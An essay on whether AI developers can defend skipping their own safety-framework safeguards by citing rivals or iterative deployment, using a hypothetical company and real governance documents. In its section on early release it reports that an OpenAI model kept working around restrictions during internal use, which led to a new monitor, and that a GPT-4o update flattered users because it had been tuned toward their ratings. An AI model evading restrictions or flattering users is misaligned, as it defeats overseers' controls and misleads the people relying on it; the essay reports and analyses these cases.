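# "If we don't build it, someone less careful will": competitive necessity as a mission defence for risky AI deployment

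## What a mission-breach claim is, and how directors answer it

A mission-breach claim is a legal claim that an organisation's directors acted against the purpose in its charter. Such claims matter for artificial intelligence because some leading developers have charters that commit them to the good of humanity, and have also published rules for when they will hold back a dangerous model. If such a company releases a model that its own rules would have stopped, a shareholder or a state attorney general might argue that the directors acted against the company's purpose. The directors can reply with the competitive-necessity argument that the risky release served that purpose because less careful rivals would otherwise have taken the lead.

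Suppose Larkfield is a for-profit AI developer in Delaware whose charter commits it to developing advanced AI safely for the benefit of humanity. It has published a danger threshold, which a model crosses if tests show that it could give real help to someone with ordinary scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Larkfield has said it will not release such a model until a filter that blocks these requests has passed an outside test. In March its new model crosses the threshold, and the filter will not be ready for another four months. The same week a rival, Brannock, releases a model about as capable, with weaker protections. Larkfield's head of safety advises waiting, but its seven directors vote five to two to release the model without the filter. According to the minutes, the release serves humanity because waiting would give customers, money and influence over industry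 practices to a less careful company, while early use would teach everyone how such models go wrong.

This is a framework breach, meaning a decision to train or release a model that the developer's own framework did not allow at the time. If the directors had rewritten the threshold before they voted, there would have been no breach, and companies do revise their frameworks. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

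### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess severe risks and what safeguards it will apply before training or releasing a model. Most of its commitments are conditional promises that if a model can do a specified level of harm, the company will have a specified protection in place first.

Companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counted twelve that had followed through. California has since passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to write, publish and implement a framework. A California Assembly analysis describes these developers as companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with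 extraordinary amounts of computing power.

A company can have more than one safety framework. OpenAI has used its Preparedness Framework since before California's SB 53, and in May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one and points out that only a breach of the newer one exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. Such a penalty is separate from a mission-breach claim, because California would be punishing the broken promise itself and would not have to prove anything about the company's mission.

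### Charitable purposes and public benefit corporations

A charitable purpose is the public purpose for which a nonprofit must legally use its assets. A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for departing from that purpose, so state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI says that office has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* points out that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, building it is not the mission. In principle, the mission could succeed with AGI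 built by someone else.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders and may serve other people's interests only as a means to that end. The state's Court of Chancery drew this contrast in July 2026, in a case that Greco and Guarnera (2026) call a landmark in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. Few PBCs are publicly traded. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, names the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among them, both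 far smaller than the AI companies.

Anthropic is a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI combines a nonprofit with a PBC. The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group, a commercial company that became a PBC in October 2025 and adopted the nonprofit's charitable mission as its public benefit. The attorneys general obtained a condition that, on safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only that mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

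The two purposes differ in a way that could matter in court. Anthropic's requires the development itself to be responsible, so a claimant could argue that skipping a promised safeguard is irresponsible whatever good came of it. OpenAI's purpose names only a result, so a claim against its directors has to depend on consequences, which the directors would rather talk about. Anthropic also uses a looser everyday version of the purpose in its charter. In announcing a new trustee, it gave its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which is more a goal for the whole world than a standard for one company's conduct.

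### Who controls the two companies

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But it held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. But Ortutay reports that the trust chooses only three of the seven directors outright, and that the seventh needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026)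 concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, when they opened well above their $83 offer price (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Shareholders can now sue over the balancing duty with a much smaller percentage stake, because Delaware relaxes the ownership requirement when a PBC's shares trade on a national exchange.

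Release decisions at real AI companies are less clear-cut than Larkfield's board vote. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, although a safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board. If an executive decides alone, a claimant has to argue that the directors failed to step in, which is a less direct complaint than the one against Larkfield's five directors.

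### The claimant's reasoning

A shareholder who sues Larkfield's directors faces a difficulty because "the benefit of humanity" is so broad that almost any decision can be made to fit it. The experts Ortutay interviewed saw the same problem in Anthropic's filing, which they thought gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The framework helps the claimant get around this by turning a vague purpose into a test that a model either passes or fails.

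1. Larkfield's charter commits its directors to developing advanced AI safely for humanity's benefit.
2. In its framework, the company set out what that commitment requires for a model this dangerous: no release without the filter.
3. The directors released the model without the filter.
4. So the directors did what their commitment forbade, and breached the mission.

Nobody at Larkfield disputes that the release happened. The claim mainly depends on the idea that the framework spells out the mission, which has reasonable support. The company wrote the framework with its own experts, when no particular launch was at stake. If it has also shown the framework to regulators, customers and recruits as proof of its seriousness, it will have trouble calling it a working paper once it becomes inconvenient.

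A more careful claimant would argue that the framework is evidence of what the mission requires, rather than its definition. If the framework defined the mission, each of its eight amendments since 2023 would have changed Anthropic's mission, and nobody thinks they did. The framework is probably the best evidence available, given who wrote it and when. Amendments would not defeat this argument, but the directors could answer it with evidence of their own.

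Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's framework in roughly this weaker way. Its September 2026 report, in a section on OpenAI's adherence to its mission, lists inconsistent compliance with the Preparedness Framework as a warning sign. For example, OpenAI had put off writing the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, intending to add them before any model reached that level. It then designated a model named Astra as critical in cyber operations before writing them, and the campaign accuses it of improvising protections. The campaign acknowledges that OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, and that it promised in August to update the framework. This falls well short of Larkfield's case, because a company that is late in writing its rules, and slows down while it writes them, has not released a model in defiance of them. But in both cases, a departure from the framework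 is treated as a reason to doubt the mission.

### The directors' answer

Larkfield's directors can grant every fact and still deny that they breached the mission. They argue that the framework is only a means to the mission, and that the company wrote it assuming that holding a model back would keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. After Brannock's release, they say, the ability was already in circulation, and a four-month wait would mainly have moved Larkfield's customers to a product with weaker protections. They conclude that, on the day of the vote, departing from the framework served humanity better than following it would have, and that they owe their loyalty to the mission rather than the framework.

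The minutes contain a second reason, iterative deployment, which does not depend on Brannock. This is the practice of releasing successive models early so that developers and society learn from their use before models become more dangerous. If it works as its supporters hope, Larkfield's release did some good even if no rival was making progress.

Anthropic published parts of this answer years ago, when it first described the LTBT in detail. It wrote that its ability to do effective safety research depends on building frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in existence. It also wrote that it had to stay technically and commercially viable to foster a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier leads its rivals to adopt better safety practices. The same announcement gave whether to deploy a particular system as an example of a decision that PBC status leaves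 to the board's discretion. Anthropic was not defending a framework breach, but a lawyer for Larkfield's directors would find most of the material for this answer there.

This kind of answer can be reasonable. If a hospital requires two surgeons for an operation, but one is stuck in the snow and the patient is bleeding, nobody would accuse the other of betraying the hospital's purpose by operating alone. The claimant will reply that a snowstorm is an accident, whereas a rival's launch is about the most predictable event in the AI industry, so whoever wrote Larkfield's threshold must have expected one. Larkfield also gains customers by going ahead, while the surgeon gains nothing.

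The answer also depends on what would have happened otherwise. It assumes that customers would have left during the four months, that Brannock would have used the lead badly, and that no safer option was available, such as a release to a small group of vetted customers. Each of these could be true, but the directors had to guess at all of them in a week and under commercial pressure.

In court, the business judgment rule would help the directors. Under it, a Delaware court presumes that directors decided properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflicting interest, and it will not second-guess them even if the decision turns out badly. Directors can lose this presumption when a majority of the board has such a conflict. They will then generally have to show that a self-dealing transaction was entirely fair to the company, as Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware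 Way* explains.

The statute itself gives PBC directors a similar protection. Greco and Guarnera advise boards that want to rely on it to record in their minutes how they considered each of the interests they must balance. The line in Larkfield's minutes about serving humanity is therefore evidence the directors would show to the judge.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the directors are right that releasing a risky model, because a rival has done so or in order to learn from its use, leaves humanity better off than holding it back. The second is whether a court can test the directors' answer or must accept it from any board that was informed and had nothing personal to gain.

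## The case that careful developers must stay at the frontier

Others had made this argument before Larkfield's directors did. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", and the two launched OpenAI with several co-founders that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails released during Musk's later lawsuit and in OpenAI's own posts, opens with this exchange.

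OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about who would control the technology as about how carefully its makers would work. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". But in a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He expected OpenAI to build such technology first but sometimes withhold it.

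### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI adopted this reasoning in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

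The promise follows from the argument. A careful company has a reason to race a careless one, but racing a leader that is already careful adds no safety and makes everyone hurry. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The weakness is that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was value-aligned, at the moment when saying yes would require it to give up the most.

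The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the company's newer statement of principles has no such promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods when OpenAI has to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not say what would start such a period. He also describes OpenAI continuing its own work after the collaboration, whereas the Charter says it would stop competing.

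### The race to the top

Anthropic, whose founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, built a similar case around safety research on frontier models. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this research as a major reason for the company's existence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says the company is making "a calculated bet" by building a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to people who care less about safety.

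Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest account of how a careful developer at the frontier is supposed to reduce risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic set out to make the industry's total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published, and they would have to match any responsible practice that helped it attract staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

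Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Altman's email had proposed almost exactly that, with Google as the company to beat. A developer might therefore want to be at the frontier for two separate reasons, to get there before someone worse and to change how everyone else behaves. Anthropic relies on both, since Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Larkfield's directors can easily use only the first. Releasing a model without its promised filter might keep Larkfield ahead of Brannock, but it is unlikely to encourage Brannock to use filters.

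Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, challenged the theory in October 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was unhappy with Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked AI safety bill it had drafted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine complaints about the company, including its remark that "you can't do safety from second place", $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the removal from its framework of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

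Amodei replied on 21 October that a good fraction of these followed from a theory the company had held for years. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them ...". He listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money while making AI safer, such as refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and delaying the general release of its Mythos models. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's points better, including the remark about second place. In November he added that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading.

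This is a good defence of a strategy, which Amodei says he is looking at "as a whole", but a court hearing a mission-breach claim would look at one decision. Amodei evidently thinks a sound strategy can include mistakes, because he admits to some.

### Three claims in one argument

When Larkfield's directors say they had to release the model because Brannock would otherwise lead, they are making three claims at once:

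1. Rivals will go on building powerful AI whatever the careful company does.
2. A careful company at the frontier lowers the total risk.
3. This particular breach is necessary for the company to stay there.

The first claim is a prediction about other companies, the second is a judgement about a multi-year strategy, and the third concerns four months in the life of one product. Someone can consistently accept the first two and reject the third. A town may be better off with an honest newspaper, and that paper's competitors may print rumours whatever it does, but the honest paper does not have to print tonight's rumour to survive. Most public defences of the competitive-necessity argument address the first two claims, but justifying a framework breach depends on the third.

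### Whether rivals will proceed anyway

The first claim is strongest when applied to one company acting alone over a few months. If Larkfield waits for its filter, Brannock's model stays on sale. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow development by itself without help from regulators, as Semafor reported when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause.

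The claim that rivals will proceed regardless is weaker over several years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. He was responding to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress in AI capabilities, with limits agreed first among companies in democratic countries and later, if possible, with authoritarian governments. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible. But his plan makes sense only if rivals would slow down on some terms, so even he does not believe they will proceed at full speed whatever happens.

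The claim that rivals will carry on regardless is also somewhat circular when every company makes it. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If its competitors take the same position, each company is right that the others will carry on, and each is part of the reason they do. The directors of any one company cannot fix this by delaying on their own, but they can try to get rivals or regulators to agree to a delay. A board that has tried and failed can make the claim much more credibly than one that never asked.

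### What a place at the frontier buys

Defenders of the second claim must explain why a careful company does more good at the frontier than slightly behind it. They offer four reasons, of which safety research is the best developed. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the worst dangers might appear only in models close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. OpenAI has also said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

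These are good reasons to build a strong model, or at least to have access to one, but much weaker reasons to sell it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Larkfield's researchers could study their new model throughout the four months that customers waited for it.

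The second benefit is influence on law. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53, when AI regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Legislators have reason to listen when a leading developer says it can operate under a rule, because opponents usually object that no developer can. The third benefit is influence on norms, through the recruiting pressure Amodei describes and through imitation. Anthropic (2026) says its own framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months.

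The fourth benefit is revenue, which pays for the other three. Askell and colleagues call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it allows the company to do research on frontier models and gives it more influence on policy and industry norms. Delaying a release threatens revenue most directly, since a model earns little until customers can use it. Revenue is also the hardest of the four to check from outside, because a company that wants money to benefit humanity and one that wants it only for itself would both be keen to launch without delay.

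### When taking part lowers the risk

Amodei acknowledges that being at the frontier also has a drawback. A leading company can pull others upward more strongly, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If everyone moves faster, everyone has less time to make models safe. We can use a little algebra to work out how large this drawback can be before the second claim fails.

Suppose that if the careful company stays out, a careless rival is certain to lead, and the risk of catastrophe is then R. If the company takes part, it has a chance q of leading, and in that case the risk is r, which is lower than R. Its presence also speeds everyone up, which adds d to the risk whoever leads. The total risk with the company taking part is

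q × r + (1 − q) × R + d

which is the same as R − q(R − r) + d. Since the risk without the company is R, taking part lowers the risk only if

q(R − r) > d.

If q is 50%, R is 20% and r is 10%, the left side is half of ten points, so the break-even value of d is 5 points. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones. If the company's presence adds 3 points of risk by speeding everyone up, the total risk is 18%, compared with 20% without the company. If it adds 6 points, the total is 21%, and the world would be safer without the company.

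The break-even point moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| What changes | Risk if the company stays out | Risk if it takes part, before adding d | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Rivals copy its safeguards, so R falls to 16% when it takes part | 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| It is only slightly safer than its rivals, with r at 18% | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
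| Another careful company would lead 30% of the time anyway | 17% | 15% | 2 points |

The second row is the race to the top, which lets the careful company do good even when it loses. This makes Amodei's version of the argument stronger than Altman's original. In the last row, the overall chance of a careful leader is still 50% if the company takes part, but it would be 30% without the company, so taking part adds only 20 points. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe themselves as careful. If both are right, each should conclude that its own presence matters less because the other is there. The Charter's promise to step aside covers the extreme case, in which a careful project is already about to win and beating it would not reduce the risk.

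How much safer a careful leader would be also depends on how hard AI safety turns out to be. In *Core views*, Anthropic described a range of possibilities. If safety is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whoever leads, so R and r are both small. If it is practically impossible, both are large, and Anthropic said its role would then be to gather evidence and sound the alarm. A careful leader makes the biggest difference in between, where disaster is a real possibility but enough focused work can prevent it. The second claim therefore depends partly on the world being in this middle range. In 2023, Anthropic considered the whole range plausible and said it should act as though the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise.

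The speeding-up term, d, is the extra risk across the whole field compared with a world in which the company had stayed out, and it is the hardest term to estimate. Signs of speeding up appeared within days of OpenAI's launch, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits and OpenAI raised its founding team's pay by $100,000 each. In a comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two supposedly safety-minded companies, were speeding up AI progress by racing each other. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. These examples don't measure d, because some of that speed would have come anyway.

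A company with many competitors probably adds little to d, because the others are already racing. A commenter on *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* accepts that this may be true, but doubts that Anthropic can get much of a lead over more dangerous developers when everyone is racing to automate AI research. Without a lead, q is small too. If q is 10% and the other numbers stay the same, taking part is worth only one point of risk.

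The same tension appears at the front of the race, where whatever raises q tends to raise d. Suppose the company starts with a q of 50% and a d of 3 points, for a total of 18%. If it then pushes harder and raises q to 60% and d to 5 points, the total rises to 19%. This is still better than the 20% the world would face without the company, so the second claim holds, but the extra push increased the total by a point.

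### Whether this breach is necessary

If directors breach their company's own framework by skipping safeguards to keep its place at the frontier, the company becomes less careful, and its presence there may do less good.

Suppose that releasing without the filter keeps Larkfield's chance of leading at 50% but raises the risk when it leads from 10% to 12%. With d at 3 points, the total risk is 19%. If Larkfield waits for the filter, r stays at 10% but its chance of leading may fall. If it falls to 45%, the total is 18.5%, and waiting was better. If it falls to 20%, the total is 21%, and the directors were right to release. The break-even point is 40%, so on these numbers, which are invented like the earlier ones, the breach is justified only if waiting four months would lower Larkfield's chance of leading by more than ten percentage points. If the drop would be smaller, the first two claims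 hold and the third fails.

That is a lot to lose in four months, but it is not absurd. The directors' best argument is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, so a small lead can grow into a large one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. If the race works this way, a short delay at the wrong time could decide it. Even so, Larkfield could use the new model internally to speed up its research while the public waited, although this would carry its own risks. Delaying the release would lose it revenue and customers, and the directors would need to show that these losses would push it out of the lead rather than just hurt one quarter's results.

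They would also have to explain why no milder option would work. Besides releasing the model only to vetted customers, Larkfield could switch off its biology features or put more engineers on the filter. A full release is necessary only if the alternatives fail, and the meeting's minutes, which may be incomplete, record only a comparison between a full release and waiting.

Anthropic has been careful about when the third claim applies. In its February 2026 framework, it warned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It described this situation as one that had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that wording in a later version. A board that wants to rely on the same reasoning needs evidence that the situation has now arisen. Brannock's launch is some evidence,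 but a competitor releasing a product in the same week does not show that careful companies have lost control of the industry.

A company that believes in the race to the top has another reason to avoid a breach. In that race, as Amodei describes it, companies show by example that responsible practices are possible. If Larkfield drops its filter in the week a rival launches, Brannock's managers learn that the practice does not survive competition, and Larkfield's recruits can no longer point to the filter when they explain their choice to the companies they turned down. The calculation above left out this effect, which could make the breach raise the risk even in the cases where Brannock leads.

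## The case that releasing early makes AI safer

The other reason in Larkfield's minutes was iterative deployment. Even a developer with no rivals would need to find out how its models fail, and the public would still need time to get used to them. OpenAI has built much of its safety policy on this argument. OpenAI's version began in 2019 with a decision to hold a model back, and it has changed a good deal since.

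### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive writing on a large scale. The company instead published a version less than a tenth of the size, and in May it described a plan for "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time so that people could study each one and OpenAI could judge the effects before releasing the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

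OpenAI released the full model that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* lists what the company had learned in nine months. People surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The lack of such evidence might mean that the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

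In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI adopted gradual release as a general policy. It wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, and that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as an example of an approach the company had abandoned. OpenAI said it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, and that people who expect a leap can only practise for it by treating today's models with exaggerated caution. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Ijaz's *Former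 OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company* reports a former employee's charge that OpenAI was altering its safety history. The 2019 documents support the charge, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied the results of each, which is iterative deployment with more caution at the start.

In July 2026, OpenAI attached more conditions to early release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) still defends iterative deployment because "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", but it recommends that the company limit and monitor deployment, be able to pause it or roll it back, and strengthen safeguards before giving more people access. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin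 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their proposal would require safeguards before each step up, whereas Larkfield's directors took the step first and postponed the safeguard.

### What early release is supposed to do

The best-supported benefit is that real use exposes failures that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it, and sometimes succeeded during limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and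 OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

This is good evidence that a developer can learn things from use that it did not learn from tests, even though OpenAI was assessing its own work. It is weaker evidence for public release, because OpenAI learned this from its own staff. Better testing may also reduce what a company needs to learn from use. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method that replays past conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave after launch. *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (AI Brief, 2026) reports that the method exposed at least one kind of misbehaviour before release.

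Early release is also supposed to help institutions adapt in small steps. Schools, courts and legislatures can adjust to a slightly better model more easily than to a vastly better one, and they can do so while less is at stake. OpenAI says in *AI progress and recommendations* that it has long felt that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". But institutions also need time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. If a new model comes out every few weeks, nobody will have finished studying its predecessor's effects, even though each step may be small.

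A related argument is that withholding models makes the next release a larger jump in ability. Suppose a developer's best model improves by one unit a month. With a release every three months, the public has to absorb three units at a time, but after a year without releases it has to absorb twelve at once. The argument doesn't apply to a developer that also stops improving its models, because it would have no larger jump to release.

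For Larkfield, the extra jump would be at most four months of progress, and probably less, because the public is already using Brannock's model, which is about as capable. The directors' two reasons conflict, because if Brannock has already made this ability public, society has less to learn from a second model that does the same thing. The directors could still learn how their own model fails, which matters to Larkfield but is a much smaller benefit than the one described in the minutes.

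### Small failures before large ones

The most ambitious claim for early release is that it lets AI fail while the failures are still small. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, offer an argument that a defender could borrow, though their own target is safety measures rather than delay. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would only make the fall worse. They then apply the same reasoning to AI:

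1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make matters worse.
5. So we should not provide the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that looks absurd. They consider three responses. An optimist can deny the first premise, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Someone who believes in mitigation can deny the second, because we can prepare to limit the damage, as a net protects the climber. A holist looks beyond the first failure and may say that people will learn from it.

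They doubt that any of these would work. They argue that all safety measures depend on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed in balance on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough. They add that lessons from one failure may spread too slowly to keep up with the technology.

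That last point is a problem for anyone who uses the climber to defend early release. The argument favours failing early, but iterative deployment also needs people to learn from the failure, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people will learn fast enough. The holist they describe thinks that a minor fall may teach the climber very little, whereas a broken ankle would force her to change her approach. The early failure could also be too large for a director to want to defend it in court as a useful lesson, since they suggest counting as a failure any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

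A commenter on a forum post about the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objected that it ignores the option of a pause, the safety measure many people most want. A pause would let the climber stay at four feet. Waiting for Larkfield's filter is only partly like this, since the company might keep training stronger models in the meantime. But the objection shows that a developer can avoid a worse fall without arranging an earlier one.

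Even a clear warning may not lead to the right response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a small disaster as a successful warning only if it leads to effective action. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they must now rush to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

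### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users disliked the update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Expert staff tried the model by hand. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated results generally looked good, and users liked the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*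 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the update felt off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it, which it later said was "the wrong call".

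OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found that the model could fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its engineers concluded that the update had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery.

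OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly point out that the company found the fault, removed it and announced changes to its procedures in about a week.

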